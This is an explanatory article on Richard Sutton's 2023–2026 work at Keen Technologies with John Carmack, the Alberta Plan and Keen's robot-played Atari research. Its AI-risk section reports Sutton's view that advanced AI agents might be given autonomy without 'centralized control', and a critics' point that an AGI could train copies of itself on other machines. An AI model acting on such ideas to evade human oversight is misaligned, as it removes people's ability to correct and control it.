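# Richard Sutton at Keen Technologies and the link to Amii in Alberta, 2023 to 2026

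## Sutton, Carmack and Alberta before the partnership

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns by trial and error. On 25 September 2023, he and John Carmack, the programmer of the video games Doom and Quake, announced that they would work together at Keen Technologies, Carmack's startup in Dallas. Keen's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and do the wide range of things that people can. Sutton was then Chief Scientific Advisor at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), which published the news in *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023). Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed left Keen in July 2026 to start their own company, Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI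 pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the system that learns is called the agent. An agent could be a program that runs the heating in a greenhouse. Every minute it gets an observation (the temperature inside and out, and the hour) and takes an action (turning the burner up, turning it down or leaving it alone). It also gets a reward, a single number that drops when the plants are cold and drops a little with every unit of gas used. Nobody gives the program the right setting for a given evening. It tries settings and shifts towards those that bring more reward in the long run. This is hard because the effect of an action can be delayed. Heat added at dusk may only improve the reward at four in the morning, and by then the program has taken several hundred other actions that could have caused the improvement.

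Sutton's best-known method is temporal-difference learning. The agent repeatedly predicts the reward still to come, and when a new prediction differs from the previous one, it corrects the previous one immediately, without waiting for the final outcome. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, called this the "foremost contribution" of Sutton and Andrew Barto, his doctoral supervisor.

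Developers first train a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, on vast amounts of text until it predicts the next word well. A second round of training uses some reinforcement learning, often with human evaluators (Fortune, 2026). Developers then usually fix the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and put it to use. Sutton's disagreement with the mainstream is partly about reinforcement learning, but his main objection is that the learning stops. Snyder and Hemmadi (2023), in *Why DeepMind Alberta won’t be part of Google’s AI future*, quoted him as saying in 2021, "We don't have learning systems; we have learned systems." The alternative is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning for as long as it is in use.

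The contrast has exceptions, and Javed raised one in a 2026 podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested in Keen. The coding tool Cursor collects data from many users and updates its autocomplete model in batches. Javed counted this as continual learning but considered it inefficient, because no single user can teach a private copy of the model anything specific.

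### Sutton in Edmonton

Sutton and Barto began working together at the University of Massachusetts in 1978. In the early 1980s, they turned observations from psychology into a general framework for learning from reward. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, came out in 1998 and is still the standard reference. They shared the 2024 Turing Award, which ACM announced in March 2025, a year and a half after Sutton joined Keen.

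He had moved to Alberta from AT&T's research laboratories in 2003 to launch a $6.75-million AI programme, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*, and founded the university's reinforcement learning laboratory. Marc Bellemare, who came to Edmonton for his doctorate in 2007, told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that the university was "the best place in the world" for reinforcement learning, then known as "the discipline that doesn't work". Sutton's students there included David Silver, who later led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Cam Linke, now Amii's chief executive, was also one of his students there, according to Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*.

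People outside the field know Sutton best for his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). In it, he looked back over seventy years of AI and found the same pattern in speech recognition, computer vision, chess and Go. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while. Then computing gets cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it, above all search and learning, overtake the handcrafted ones. Sutton granted that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but argued that in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the other.

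Sutton told Sequoia's interviewers that language models support the essay in two ways. They have already allowed an enormous expansion of computing, as the essay would predict. They also depend on human writing, which is finite, so he expects them to become another case in which reliance on human knowledge holds a system back.

Amii is an offshoot of the University of Alberta. It is one of three national centres in Canada's federal AI strategy, along with Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Linke dated its launch to 2017, when it had 11 research fellows. By January 2023 it had 31. Many of them, including Sutton, are also professors at the university, which makes it easy to confuse the two institutions.

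### DeepMind comes and goes

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, announced on 5 July 2017 that it would open a research centre in Edmonton, as Fortune (2017) reported. It was the company's first outside Britain. Sutton, whom DeepMind described as its first ever advisor, led the office with two other Alberta professors, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. All three kept their university posts. In a University of Alberta profile, Sutton's colleague Jonathan Schaeffer asked whether DeepMind would have come without him and answered, "Probably not." The office occupied half the second floor of the Amii building. Sutton later held his job at Keen, too, alongside his posts at the university and Amii.

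In January 2023 Google's parent, Alphabet, closed DeepMind's Edmonton office as part of wider cuts. A spokesperson, Lauren Skelly, told The Canadian Press that Edmonton was the only international site DeepMind managed directly, and so took more resources to run (*Alphabet to close Edmonton office of AI subsidiary DeepMind*, 2023). Linke, who warned that he was speculating from outside, suggested a further reason: ChatGPT had just appeared, Google's search business looked exposed, and the Edmonton team did little work on language models.

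When DeepMind closed its Edmonton office, it offered the researchers there places at other offices. Sutton stayed in Alberta and said in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind* (Snyder, 2023) that he was leaving Google. "At DeepMind we weren't entirely our own masters," he said. He called language models "the flavour of the month, or maybe the flavour of the decade", and did not think they were the most fruitful way to make fundamental progress. He left because the office closed, not over language models, but that disagreement explains why he sounded relieved.

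At that point he was thinking of a small independent research body but had not decided between a non-profit and a startup. In March he told Kennedy-Glans (2023), in *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind*, that he would set up a non-profit for pure research, with money from donors and no patents. He agreed that it would resemble OpenAI before that company turned commercial. In May he presented the plan at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reports that he distinguished there between "tool AI" such as ChatGPT, which is powerful only in a person's hands, and "agent AI", which learns and adapts from its own experience. He also called fears that AI could cause human extinction unfounded.

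The non-profit became the Openmind Research Institute. In June it had a staff of three, all from DeepMind's Edmonton office: Sutton, the research scientist Joseph Modayil and Melanie Marvin, who ran operations. Golob (2023), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*, gave October as the launch date. It opened somewhat later, with $4.8 million from the Canadian arm of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Academica's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding* reported that neither side would claim intellectual property and that Openmind was "adamant" that Huawei could not influence the research. Sutton therefore joined Keen while he was still setting up Openmind, and he kept both roles. His Amii profile page, *Richard S. Sutton*, listed him as a research scientist at Keen and founder of Openmind.

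### The Alberta Plan

Openmind's purpose was to carry out *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, which Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) published while all three were still at DeepMind. The plan covers the next five to ten years and leaves immediate applications aside. Its aim is to understand and build long-lived agents that learn to predict and control their sensory input, especially reward, in a world vastly more complex than they are.

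The plan's agents learn from ordinary experience, without prepared training sets or human labels. They also follow what Sutton and colleagues call temporal uniformity, which means that the algorithm treats every moment the same way. An agent that learns at all learns at every step, with no separate training period before it is used. Sutton and colleagues argue that this is necessary because the world is too large for an agent to ever hold more than a rough approximation of it. The approximation therefore has to fit the part of the world the agent is in now, and change when the agent moves on or the world changes.

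Sequoia's Sonya Huang challenged Sutton and Javed by noting that self-driving car companies have trained their systems largely in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and fix them each time they failed to match real roads, whereas an agent that learned its own model of the world could fix the model itself. He describes the engineering work fairly, though a company may be happy to do it for a valuable enough task.

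The 12 steps begin with the smallest problem that still contains the difficulty. In step one, a simple system predicts a number from a fixed set of inputs, or features, while the right answer slowly drifts. After each prediction, every weight changes by the product of three things:

change in weight = step size × error × input

Engineers commonly choose a single step size by hand for the whole system. The plan calls for the system to learn a separate step size for each weight. If the outdoor temperature turns out to matter in the greenhouse program and the day of the week does not, the weight for temperature should get a large step size and the weight for the day a tiny one.

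Step two lets the system invent features, such as "cold outside and windy". It can keep only a limited number, so it must also test them and discard the least useful. Steps three to six extend these methods to predictions over time and to choosing actions. Steps seven to nine add planning, in which the agent uses a learned model of the world to simulate actions. In step ten the agent sets itself subtasks (such as warming the floor before sunset), learns how to achieve each one, learns what tends to follow, and plans with those larger units. Step eleven, Oak, keeps assessing all these parts and replaces the useless ones. Sutton's company later took its name from this step. The last step is an agent that amplifies the intelligence of another agent or a person.

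Sutton and colleagues called all research plans "suspect and provisional" and expected people to work on the steps out of order. Even so, Sutton singles out the second step, titled "Supervised feature finding" in the 2022 text. In the Sequoia interview he called it "continual deep learning" and said it was almost the most important step "because it unlocks everything else". An agent that plans needs to keep its model of the world current, and today's deep networks are bad at this. Naively training a network on a single new example damages what it has already learned, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

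Sutton says this is "totally curable". Tiny step sizes on most weights would protect old knowledge, and new units with random weights would preserve the network's ability to learn. Continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*, keeps adding such units. He described combining the two ideas really well as something "we hope to do in the next couple years", so the plan's second step was still unfinished four years after the plan appeared. Javed added that existing models could not simply switch to such methods and that someone would have to train a new one from scratch.

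### Carmack and Keen

Carmack came to AI from engineering. He had co-founded the games company id Software and run a rocket company, Armadillo Aerospace. He then became chief technology officer of Oculus, the virtual reality firm that Facebook (now Meta) bought for $2 billion in 2014. OpenAI tried to recruit him, and although he did not join, he asked its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, for a reading list and worked through the 40 or so papers on it, as he recalled in early 2023 in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. In late 2019 he cut his role at Oculus to consulting to concentrate on AGI.

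Keen announced its first funding, US$20 million, in August 2022. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the entrepreneur Daniel Gross led the round. The other investors were Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify, the chip designer Jim Keller, Sequoia Capital and Capital Factory. Carmack could have funded the company himself, but he said in a tweet that other people's money gave him "a greater sense of discipline and determination" (quoted in Dallas Innovates, *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup*, 2022). He planned to keep spending a fifth of his time on work for Meta, but resigned that December. He wrote in a farewell note, "We constantly self-sabotage and squander effort" (quoted in Mollman, *Tech titan John Carmack leaves Meta*, 2022).

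Sources differ on when Keen began. Amii's press release of September 2023 says Carmack founded it in 2022, while Mashdigi, a technology news site, gives 2019. Amii is closer to the people involved, and Mashdigi probably gives 2019 because Carmack turned to AGI on his own that year. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence* also gives 2022 but says he left Meta first, in December 2021. He left in December 2022, four months after Keen had its funding.

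In the early 2023 interview, Carmack said that AGI was perhaps half a dozen insights away and that its program would take a few tens of thousands of lines, short enough for one person to write. He based this on human DNA, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. He estimated that the part specifying the brain comes to about 40 megabytes. If that estimate is right, it limits how long the program needs to be, but it gives little idea of how hard the program is to find. Carmack admitted that nobody knew how to build AGI.

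Carmack put the chance of "clear signs of life" in AGI at about 60% by 2030 and at 95% by 2050. By signs of life he meant a being running on computers that most people would recognise as intelligent, conscious and roughly on a human level. Sutton, in Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), had given a one-in-four chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030. Both were forecasting much the same thing, but Carmack's probability for 2030 was more than twice Sutton's.

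Carmack did not claim that Keen would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence. He said the big laboratories suffered from "groupthink". They hired from the same pool of researchers, he said, and could copy one another's products within months. A search is less likely to get stuck if it starts from many random points, and he presented his own work as one such starting point. He was reading neglected research from the 1970s to the 1990s, and he refused to spend $100 million on computing before he had the missing ideas.

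Months before the two men announced their partnership, some of Carmack's thinking was already close to that of the Edmonton researchers. He experimented with television and video games because he wanted to find out how a system that builds a model of the world by watching could also act in it. He hoped eventually to put "an entire lifetime of information and experience" through such a system, and he would have considered it a breakthrough to create the equivalent of a toddler, able to learn. But he also thought that existing deep learning tools would "almost certainly" be enough to reach AGI once the missing insights were found. The Alberta Plan starts with a more basic question, which is how a single weight should change after an error.

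## What was announced in September 2023

Carmack and Sutton announced their partnership on the evening of 25 September 2023 at Amii's headquarters on Jasper Avenue in Edmonton. Amii's event page, *Fireside Chat* (2023), had advertised only a free 45-minute "casual conversation" in which Michael Bowling, one of Sutton's co-authors on the Alberta Plan, would ask Carmack about games, rockets, virtual reality and the future of AI. It did not list Sutton as a speaker. Amii streamed the sold-out event live and ten days later posted the recording as a "special announcement", *John Carmack & Rich Sutton partner to accelerate development of AGI* (Sutton, 2023).

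In Amii's press release, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), Carmack said AI had plenty of money, computing power and data but was "still dominated by fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs". He described Sutton and himself as a little outside the mainstream, "with a focus on agency and the temporal as central themes". Agency here means that the system acts and then has to deal with the results. The temporal theme is the problem of delayed effects, as in the greenhouse. Training on text gives language models little practice at either.

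Sutton called Carmack one of the world's greatest system engineers and said the two had "a common view of what is needed to understand and create an artificial mind", but he did not explain that view. Amii pointed readers to the Alberta Plan and wrote that Sutton's work with Keen would advance "previously announced research priorities". Amii thus presented Sutton as bringing an existing programme to Keen rather than joining one of Carmack's. The two still differed on existing deep learning tools, in which Carmack had more faith than Sutton.

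Sutton was blunter with The Logic. He said he thinks of himself "a little bit as a rebel" and complained of "copycatting" in AI research, giving the rush into chatbots after ChatGPT as his example (Snyder, 2023, *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’*).

### What "joining" meant

Amii called the arrangement a partnership, and so did Dallas Innovates, which worked from the release. Snyder wrote that Sutton would join Keen, "a five-person company", and lead its research into what intelligence is and how a machine can learn it. Thubron's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*, on TechSpot, and TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized* both said that Keen had hired him. These two reports are hardly independent, because both credited The Register, a third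 technology news site.

Later evidence suggests that Sutton had a job at Keen rather than a loose collaboration with it. Amii's staff page for him listed "Research Scientist - Keen Technologies" under industry affiliations, separately from his academic posts. In July 2026 he told reporters in Shanghai that he had worked for three years at another for-profit company (Jin, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). He did not name the company, but the dates fit Keen, where he had spent almost three years.

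It is accurate to say that Sutton joined Keen, and probably right to say that he was hired in the everyday sense, though these sources don't make clear whether he received a salary, worked under contract or held shares. The claim that he would lead research comes from Snyder. A research scientist is not usually the head of research, but in a company of five, a title is weak evidence of who leads it.

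### Amii's part

Sutton gave up none of his positions in Edmonton. Amii listed four that he would keep:

- Chief Scientific Advisor at Amii
- Amii Fellow
- professor at the University of Alberta
- Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research chair funded under the federal AI strategy

The list left out Openmind, the non-profit he was setting up that autumn.

The announcement described a partnership between Sutton and Keen, rather than one between Amii and Keen. The headline of the release names Carmack and Sutton, and Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, said Amii was "proud to support our Chief Scientific Advisor and friend" in "his partnership with Keen Technologies". Amii provided the building and wrote the release. The photograph in Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* shows Carmack at a podium with Amii's logo on it, next to Sutton in an Amii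 sweater.

The release mentions no contract, payment or joint project between Keen and Amii. That omission proves little by itself, but when Huawei funded Openmind, the public learned the amount and who could claim the intellectual property. There is no comparable information about Keen and Amii. The evidence supports a partnership between Sutton and Keen, with Amii hosting and welcoming it.

Linke gave general reasons for supporting the arrangement. He called Sutton "a deep, intentional researcher", said both men had had an enormous impact on their fields, and welcomed the chance to see them "team up to move artificial intelligence forward". The arrangement kept Sutton in Edmonton eight months after Alphabet closed the DeepMind office there, which presumably benefited Amii, though Linke did not mention any benefit to the institute.

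The release also doesn't specify how Sutton would divide his time or who would own his ideas. For example, if he and a doctoral student at the university worked out a better rule for setting step sizes, and he tried it at Keen the following week, it is unclear whether either the university or Keen would have a claim to it, or whether Keen could delay a paper about it. The closest evidence is from 2026, when Sutton, again speaking to Jin, said that a for-profit company needs to protect some core technology with patents for a while, because selling good ideas pays for more research. But he was explaining Oak Lab, and his terms there don't show what his terms were at Keen.

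### The 2030 goal

According to the release, Carmack and Sutton were "deeply focused on developing a genuine AI prototype by 2030", which would include "establishing, advancing and documenting AGI signs of life".

Carmack had used the phrase "signs of life" before the partnership, when he gave the podcaster Lex Fridman his odds that "somewhere there will be signs of life of AGI in 2030", according to the transcript at Transcript.lol. That forecast covered the whole field, while the release used the phrase in a target for one very small company. Carmack put his own chances of getting there far lower. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, from early 2023, he spoke of perhaps "a couple percent", and thought the bet worth making because AGI would be worth trillions of dollars.

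Carmack and Sutton also described Keen's target differently that day. Carmack told Snyder that Keen loosely aimed to have a prototype by about 2030 with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child. Sutton said that Keen meant to develop fundamental algorithms that could contribute to an intelligent program by then.

Carmack's toddler-level AI would be the easier of the two to test. He had told Dallas Innovates that it would not be able to multiply, but that people could interact with it and teach it, and engineers and developmental psychologists could then study it. Researchers could give it toys or games that nobody had prepared it for, count how many attempts it needed, and compare the count with that of two-year-olds. A week later, they could check whether it still had the skill after learning others. Carmack also expected it to be conscious, but there is no accepted test for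 consciousness.

Researchers can test Sutton's algorithms one at a time. For example, they could run a new learning rule on a long stream of data in which the right answers keep changing, then compare its errors after a million steps with those of a standard method on the same hardware. But the phrase "could feed into" is vague enough to cover almost any useful algorithm.

Amii did not define "genuine AI" in the release, so it would be hard to show that Keen had failed to produce it. Carmack's definition of "signs of life" is a little easier to test because it depends on what most people would recognise, which a survey could measure. But a fluent chatbot might do well in that survey without any of the continual learning that Sutton considers essential.

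Some of the press coverage turned the goal into a prediction. TweakTown reported that Carmack expected AGI to be "fully realized" in 2030, which goes well beyond a toddler-level prototype. The coverage also conflicts on Sutton's view. Thubron wrote that Sutton said current coding techniques make AGI infeasible, while TweakTown reported him saying that it seems feasible with current technology. Because these paraphrases contradict each other and draw on the same Register story, neither is reliable. Both writers agree that Sutton gave 2030 as a date for a prototype showing signs of life.

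Sutton left Keen in July 2026, ending the shared deadline with more than three years still to run (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Days later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he said that AGI might need another 5, 10 or even 20 years (Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). Even the shortest of these periods ends in 2031. In the interview with Jin, he cited 2040 as the median estimate, which could be ten years too late or twenty years too early. He was talking about full AGI rather than a prototype, so this is not quite a retreat from the 2023 goal.

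### Their own doubts

"The elephant in the room is this is a small team," Sutton told the audience, while other companies had thousands of technical staff and were spending billions. He called it "truly audacious" to think that Keen could compete with them, but he thought it could, "or at least we can make a contribution", Taproot Edmonton reported. Thubron noted that Keen had raised $20 million, while Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, at least 650 times as much.

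Carmack was unsure how to reach AGI. He had said earlier that when he worked on games, rockets and virtual reality, he could see how to get to something that did not exist yet. With AGI, he told Snyder, "We don't even have line of sight." He knew that Keen had a number of problems to solve but could not list them. He had reason to think they were tractable, meaning that they would not take "some inhuman level of insight".

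In the announcement video he made the same admission and then said, "we feel there is not that much left to do". He expected something "really big and important" to be publicly visible in six to eight years, and future textbooks on building AGI to include a chapter on Keen. The admission is hard to reconcile with these statements, because it is hard to estimate how much work is left without knowing what the work is. His evidence was indirect. He had told Dallas Innovates that the past decade's progress came from "a handful of relatively simple ideas", so a few more might be enough. That may well be true, but a simple idea can still take decades to find, and he was counting on the remaining ones being found within a few years.

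Carmack and Sutton said they would concentrate on learning and not on products, but Carmack also told the audience, "I am unashamedly a capitalist", and said that the work could make him a trillionaire "if everything goes well". His interest in money did not really conflict with their focus on learning, since by his own account he had already passed up an easier fortune. Brendan Iribe, his former partner at Oculus, had wanted to start a company with him to make game content with AI, and Carmack thought it almost certain to reach a billion-dollar valuation. He declined because he feared that the first profitable use of AI would distract a company from the larger goal. As a result, Keen had no near-term business to pay for its research.

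### What they thought about AI risk

The closest thing to a comment on AI risk in the release is Linke's description of the two men as "optimistic about AI's future." Snyder, Taproot Edmonton and Thubron report no remarks about risk by either man at the event. Thubron raised the subject himself at the end of his article, noting that OpenAI had announced a team in July to reduce the dangers of AI smarter than people, including human extinction. Both men had discussed such dangers elsewhere, but not on Keen's behalf.

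In May 2023, Sutton had called the fear of extinction unfounded. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, written for the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports that at a 2023 conference he also questioned whether AI systems should always be aligned with human values, and argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. These views were consistent with his broader hopes for the field. In a talk described in Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), he had urged Alberta to aim at understanding intelligence well enough to create beings of greater intelligence, or to become them.

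He set out the politics of this in the undated abstract of another talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton), arguing that people should treat AI as they should treat one another, avoiding "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seeking decentralised cooperation. The comparison is attractive, but people cooperate partly because nobody is capable enough to do without the rest, and that might not be true of the greater beings Sutton has in mind.

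Carmack considered AGI "essentially inevitable" and expected it to do a great deal of good. He told Dallas Innovates that the world is far better with 8 billion people than it was with 50 million, and that "welcoming artificial beings into our community" would speed up progress in the same way. He pictured it in everyday terms as a remote workforce that anyone could rent, such as "five Franks today and 10 Amys".

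He had also said that he did not expect a fast takeoff, a sudden leap from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. One of his reasons was that an early AGI would depend on particular hardware and could not easily copy itself elsewhere. He thought safety work would make more sense once people had a clearer idea of what AGI looked like.

Critics concerned with AI safety replied that an AGI would not need to copy itself exactly, because it could write or train a different system to run on other machines. They also doubted that experience with earlier technology was much help, because engineers have learned to make narrow-purpose machines safe but have never had to give a general intelligence exactly the goal they meant.

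Their best argument started from Carmack's own premise that AGI is only a few insights away. If so, progress may be slow until the last insight arrives and very quick afterwards, leaving little of the time he was counting on for safety work. The toddler-level system he described is a partial answer, because researchers could study it before a more capable one existed. How much that would help depends on how long the system stayed at that level.

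## Keen's Alberta researchers and their work

By May 2025, twenty months after the announcement, Keen had six researchers, three of whom had come from Alberta. Carmack introduced them that month at Amii's Upper Bound conference. His slides, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, include the line "Richard Sutton and Alberta" and then list Sutton, Joseph Modayil, Khurram Javed, Carmack, Gloria Kennickell and Lucas Nestler.

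Modayil, who had moved with Sutton from DeepMind to Openmind, stayed at the non-profit when he joined Keen. TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, introduces him as Openmind's founder, president and research director, and a Keen paper from 2026 lists both affiliations. Two of Openmind's original three staff therefore also worked for Keen.

Javed came to the University of Alberta for a master's degree in 2018 and began a doctorate under Sutton in 2021. Javed's CV from that period gives January 2024 as his expected graduation date and does not list Keen, so he probably joined between then and the talk. Modayil joined sometime between June 2023 and May 2025. Kennickell and Nestler have no evident connection with Alberta.

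Keen had staff from Alberta. DeepMind had an office there, but there is no sign that Keen did. Amii's release about Keen described "a globally distributed team based in Dallas" and placed only Sutton in Edmonton. The 2026 paper lists the University of Alberta's location as Canada but gives none for Keen. It is unclear where Javed and Modayil did their daily work.

### The big world hypothesis

The Alberta researchers brought to Keen an argument for why learning should never stop, which they call the big world hypothesis. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it had been "floating around Alberta for five or 10 years" before Javed wrote it up. Javed presented it at the university's weekly AI Seminar on 10 March 2023, six months before the partnership, and he and Sutton published it as a short paper in 2024.

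It starts from the claim that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. Sutton considers this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that even the two largest AI systems in the world could not fully model each other. An agent's knowledge must therefore be approximate. As Amii (2023) summarised Javed's seminar, the agent cannot represent the best way of acting "even in the limit of infinite data", because it lacks the capacity to store it. As in the Alberta Plan, the agent therefore has to keep learning, so that its limited knowledge fits the part of the world it is in.

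Suppose the greenhouse program has a single weight for predicting how many degrees a unit of gas will add, and the right answer is 1 in winter and 3 in summer. The best fixed value is 2, which is wrong by a degree all year. A weight that keeps learning settles near 1 in winter and near 3 in summer, and makes large errors only when the season changes. But if the program has a second weight for the season, it can be right all year without further learning. The hypothesis assumes that the real world will always contain more such differences than an agent has weights.

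Javed concluded from this in 2023 that continual learning algorithms that need little computation are promising. Using little computation presumably helps because, when an agent is too small for its world, any computing power saved on each update can go towards a larger network.

I think the most serious objection is that an agent can adapt without changing its weights. A fixed greenhouse program could store last week's temperatures and use them to work out the season. Language models similarly use information from earlier in a conversation. Sonya Huang of Sequoia raised this with Sutton and Javed. Javed agreed that some knowledge can be held in this kind of memory, but said the weights must be able to change too. He cited people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

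That is a good example of a change too deep for a few notes in memory, but it is rare, and we can't tell from the hypothesis how often an agent in ordinary use would meet anything like it. Carmack took the objection seriously. In Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), he was "at least a little wary" that the kind of model behind chatbots might absorb reinforcement learning. He wrote that if such a model could carefully learn to do well in an environment it had never seen, that would be "an important Bitter Lesson", however inefficient.

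Researchers in Alberta have worked on another weakness, which is that studies of small agents in big worlds usually limit the agent artificially, so critics can reply that a larger computer would solve the problem. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat the agent as a program running inside the same computer as its world, so the agent is always smaller than the world. They proved that such an agent is in the same position as one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states. The first premise therefore holds for agents of any size, but a program that runs a greenhouse may still be large enough to do that job.

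### What Carmack told Upper Bound

Much of Carmack's talk was about plans he had dropped. He had wanted to build an endless "video wall" of television and games for an agent to explore out of curiosity. He had started with games for the Sega Master System, a console from the 1980s, partly "to just be a little contrarian". He gave up the Sega games because so many researchers had published results on Atari games, and he postponed video because playing several games was already hard enough. He also thought he had spent too long on small experiments and low-level code.

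Atari games had been a standard test since 2013, when DeepMind trained programs to play them from screen images. By 2025 the best programs matched or beat the top reported human scores on most of the games. But programs are usually given 200 million frames to learn a game, which is more than a month of nonstop play, while a student can learn one in about an hour. Carmack said there were still plenty of basic questions to answer with these simple games.

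His main complaint was that the usual simulator pauses the game after each frame until the agent chooses an action, then applies that action immediately. Real games and real greenhouses carry on while the agent chooses. An agent in the real world therefore always acts on slightly old information, and taking longer to decide is itself a disadvantage.

Carmack encouraged researchers to add a delay to their simulators, which takes only a few lines of code. When Keen tried it, several of the strongest simulation agents did badly. These agents learn to predict the immediate effects of their actions. Simpler temporal-difference methods did better, though their performance fell quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. Giving the stronger agents the exact delay could restore much of their performance, but Carmack thought this avoided the problem. Keen's slides give no scores for these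 comparisons.

Carmack also showed a robot that played Atari with a real joystick, and called it "kind of a stunt". A camera captured the screen, and the learning ran on a laptop. To his surprise, the hardest part was reading the score, which the agent needed as its reward. In some games the score moved around or was hidden. Keen eventually built its own game box that displayed the reward in a form the camera could read reliably.

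### Physical Atari

Keen described the finished version a year later in *Physical Atari* (2026). The paper lists Javed, Modayil, Kennickell, Sutton and Carmack as its authors, in that order, all under Keen Technologies. Sutton is also affiliated with the University of Alberta, and Modayil with Openmind. Nestler appears only in the acknowledgements. The paper was accepted for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026, by which time Sutton and Javed had left the company.

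The system has two main parts. The first, the Atari Devbox, is a small computer with a 5-inch screen that runs the games at 60 frames a second. It also displays square black-and-white markers, similar to QR codes, beside the game. The system uses these markers to locate the picture in the camera's view and detect whether the agent has just gained or lost a reward. The second part, the Robotroller, uses three motors to move the stick and press the button on an ordinary Atari controller. The system also uses an off-the-shelf camera and a desktop computer. A laboratory can build the system for under US$1,000.

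Most of the design work went into making the robot last. Plastic gears in the motors wore out, so the team switched to metal ones. Then the controller began to fail because the robot jerked it more roughly than people do. The team smoothed the movements and added what they call a reflex, which makes a motor go limp for a thousandth of a second if it draws too much current. After that, the robots ran for weeks.

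The system takes about 165 milliseconds to move the joystick in response to something appearing on the screen. That is close to human reaction time and lasts about ten frames of the game. The figure excludes the time a neural network needs to choose an action.

Javed and colleagues used one fairly conventional agent rather than comparing different algorithms. The agent was a deep network that estimated future reward from the camera image and its own recent actions. Including those actions helped with the delay because the agent could account for moves that hadn't yet had an effect. Every fourth frame, it learned from its four latest experiences and twelve drawn at random from a replay buffer, a store of its past experience.

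The agent learned Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo separately, for about five and a half hours each time. The team ran each game four or five times, for about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to step in. The agent improved at all six games, which shows that the platform works and that a standard method can learn on a real robot in an afternoon. The team did not compare the agent with people, or with an agent trained in a simulator and then moved to the robot. They suggest the second comparison as future work.

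Another experiment is more directly relevant to continual learning. The team trained each agent for six hours, then tested it on its own robot and on a second robot built to the same design. Every agent did worse on the second one. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. When the team then let agents keep learning on the new robot in two of the games, their play improved.

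Javed and colleagues conclude that robots need to adapt while in use. Their result supports this for an agent trained with only one joystick. They did not test an agent trained with twenty slightly different joysticks, and such an agent might have tolerated the differences without further learning. That would have been a harder test of the big world hypothesis, because a supporter of fixed models would use this kind of varied training to prepare a robot for a new body.

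### Eight games, one after another

In *Physical Atari*, the agent started afresh with each game. Carmack had proposed something harder at Upper Bound: a benchmark in which one agent plays a series of games and then goes through the series again. His slide put question marks after the main numbers, so this was a sketch. It had eight games, three cycles and 400,000 frames, which must mean 400,000 for each game in each cycle, because he compared the total with an existing test called Atari 100k:

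8 games × 3 cycles × 400,000 frames = 9.6 million frames

26 games × 400,000 frames = 10.4 million frames

Atari 100k gives an agent a little under two hours of play per game, or 100,000 decisions lasting four frames each. It covers 26 games, but the agent learns each one separately. Carmack's version would use about 8% fewer frames in total and test different abilities.

If the first game is Pong, the agent plays it for 400,000 frames, then spends 2.8 million frames, about 13 hours, on the other seven games before returning to Pong. People keep a good part of a skill for years without practice, but according to Carmack, agents of the time would return to a game playing almost at random. They relearned it faster than they had the first time, so they had retained something, but he called the loss "unacceptable".

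Separate training on each game never reveals this kind of forgetting. It also doesn't show whether a network gradually loses the ability to learn new things, or whether learning seven games makes the eighth easier. Carmack pointed out that it could make the eighth harder. Gato, a DeepMind system trained on many tasks, had more trouble with a new Atari game after learning others than a network trained from scratch.

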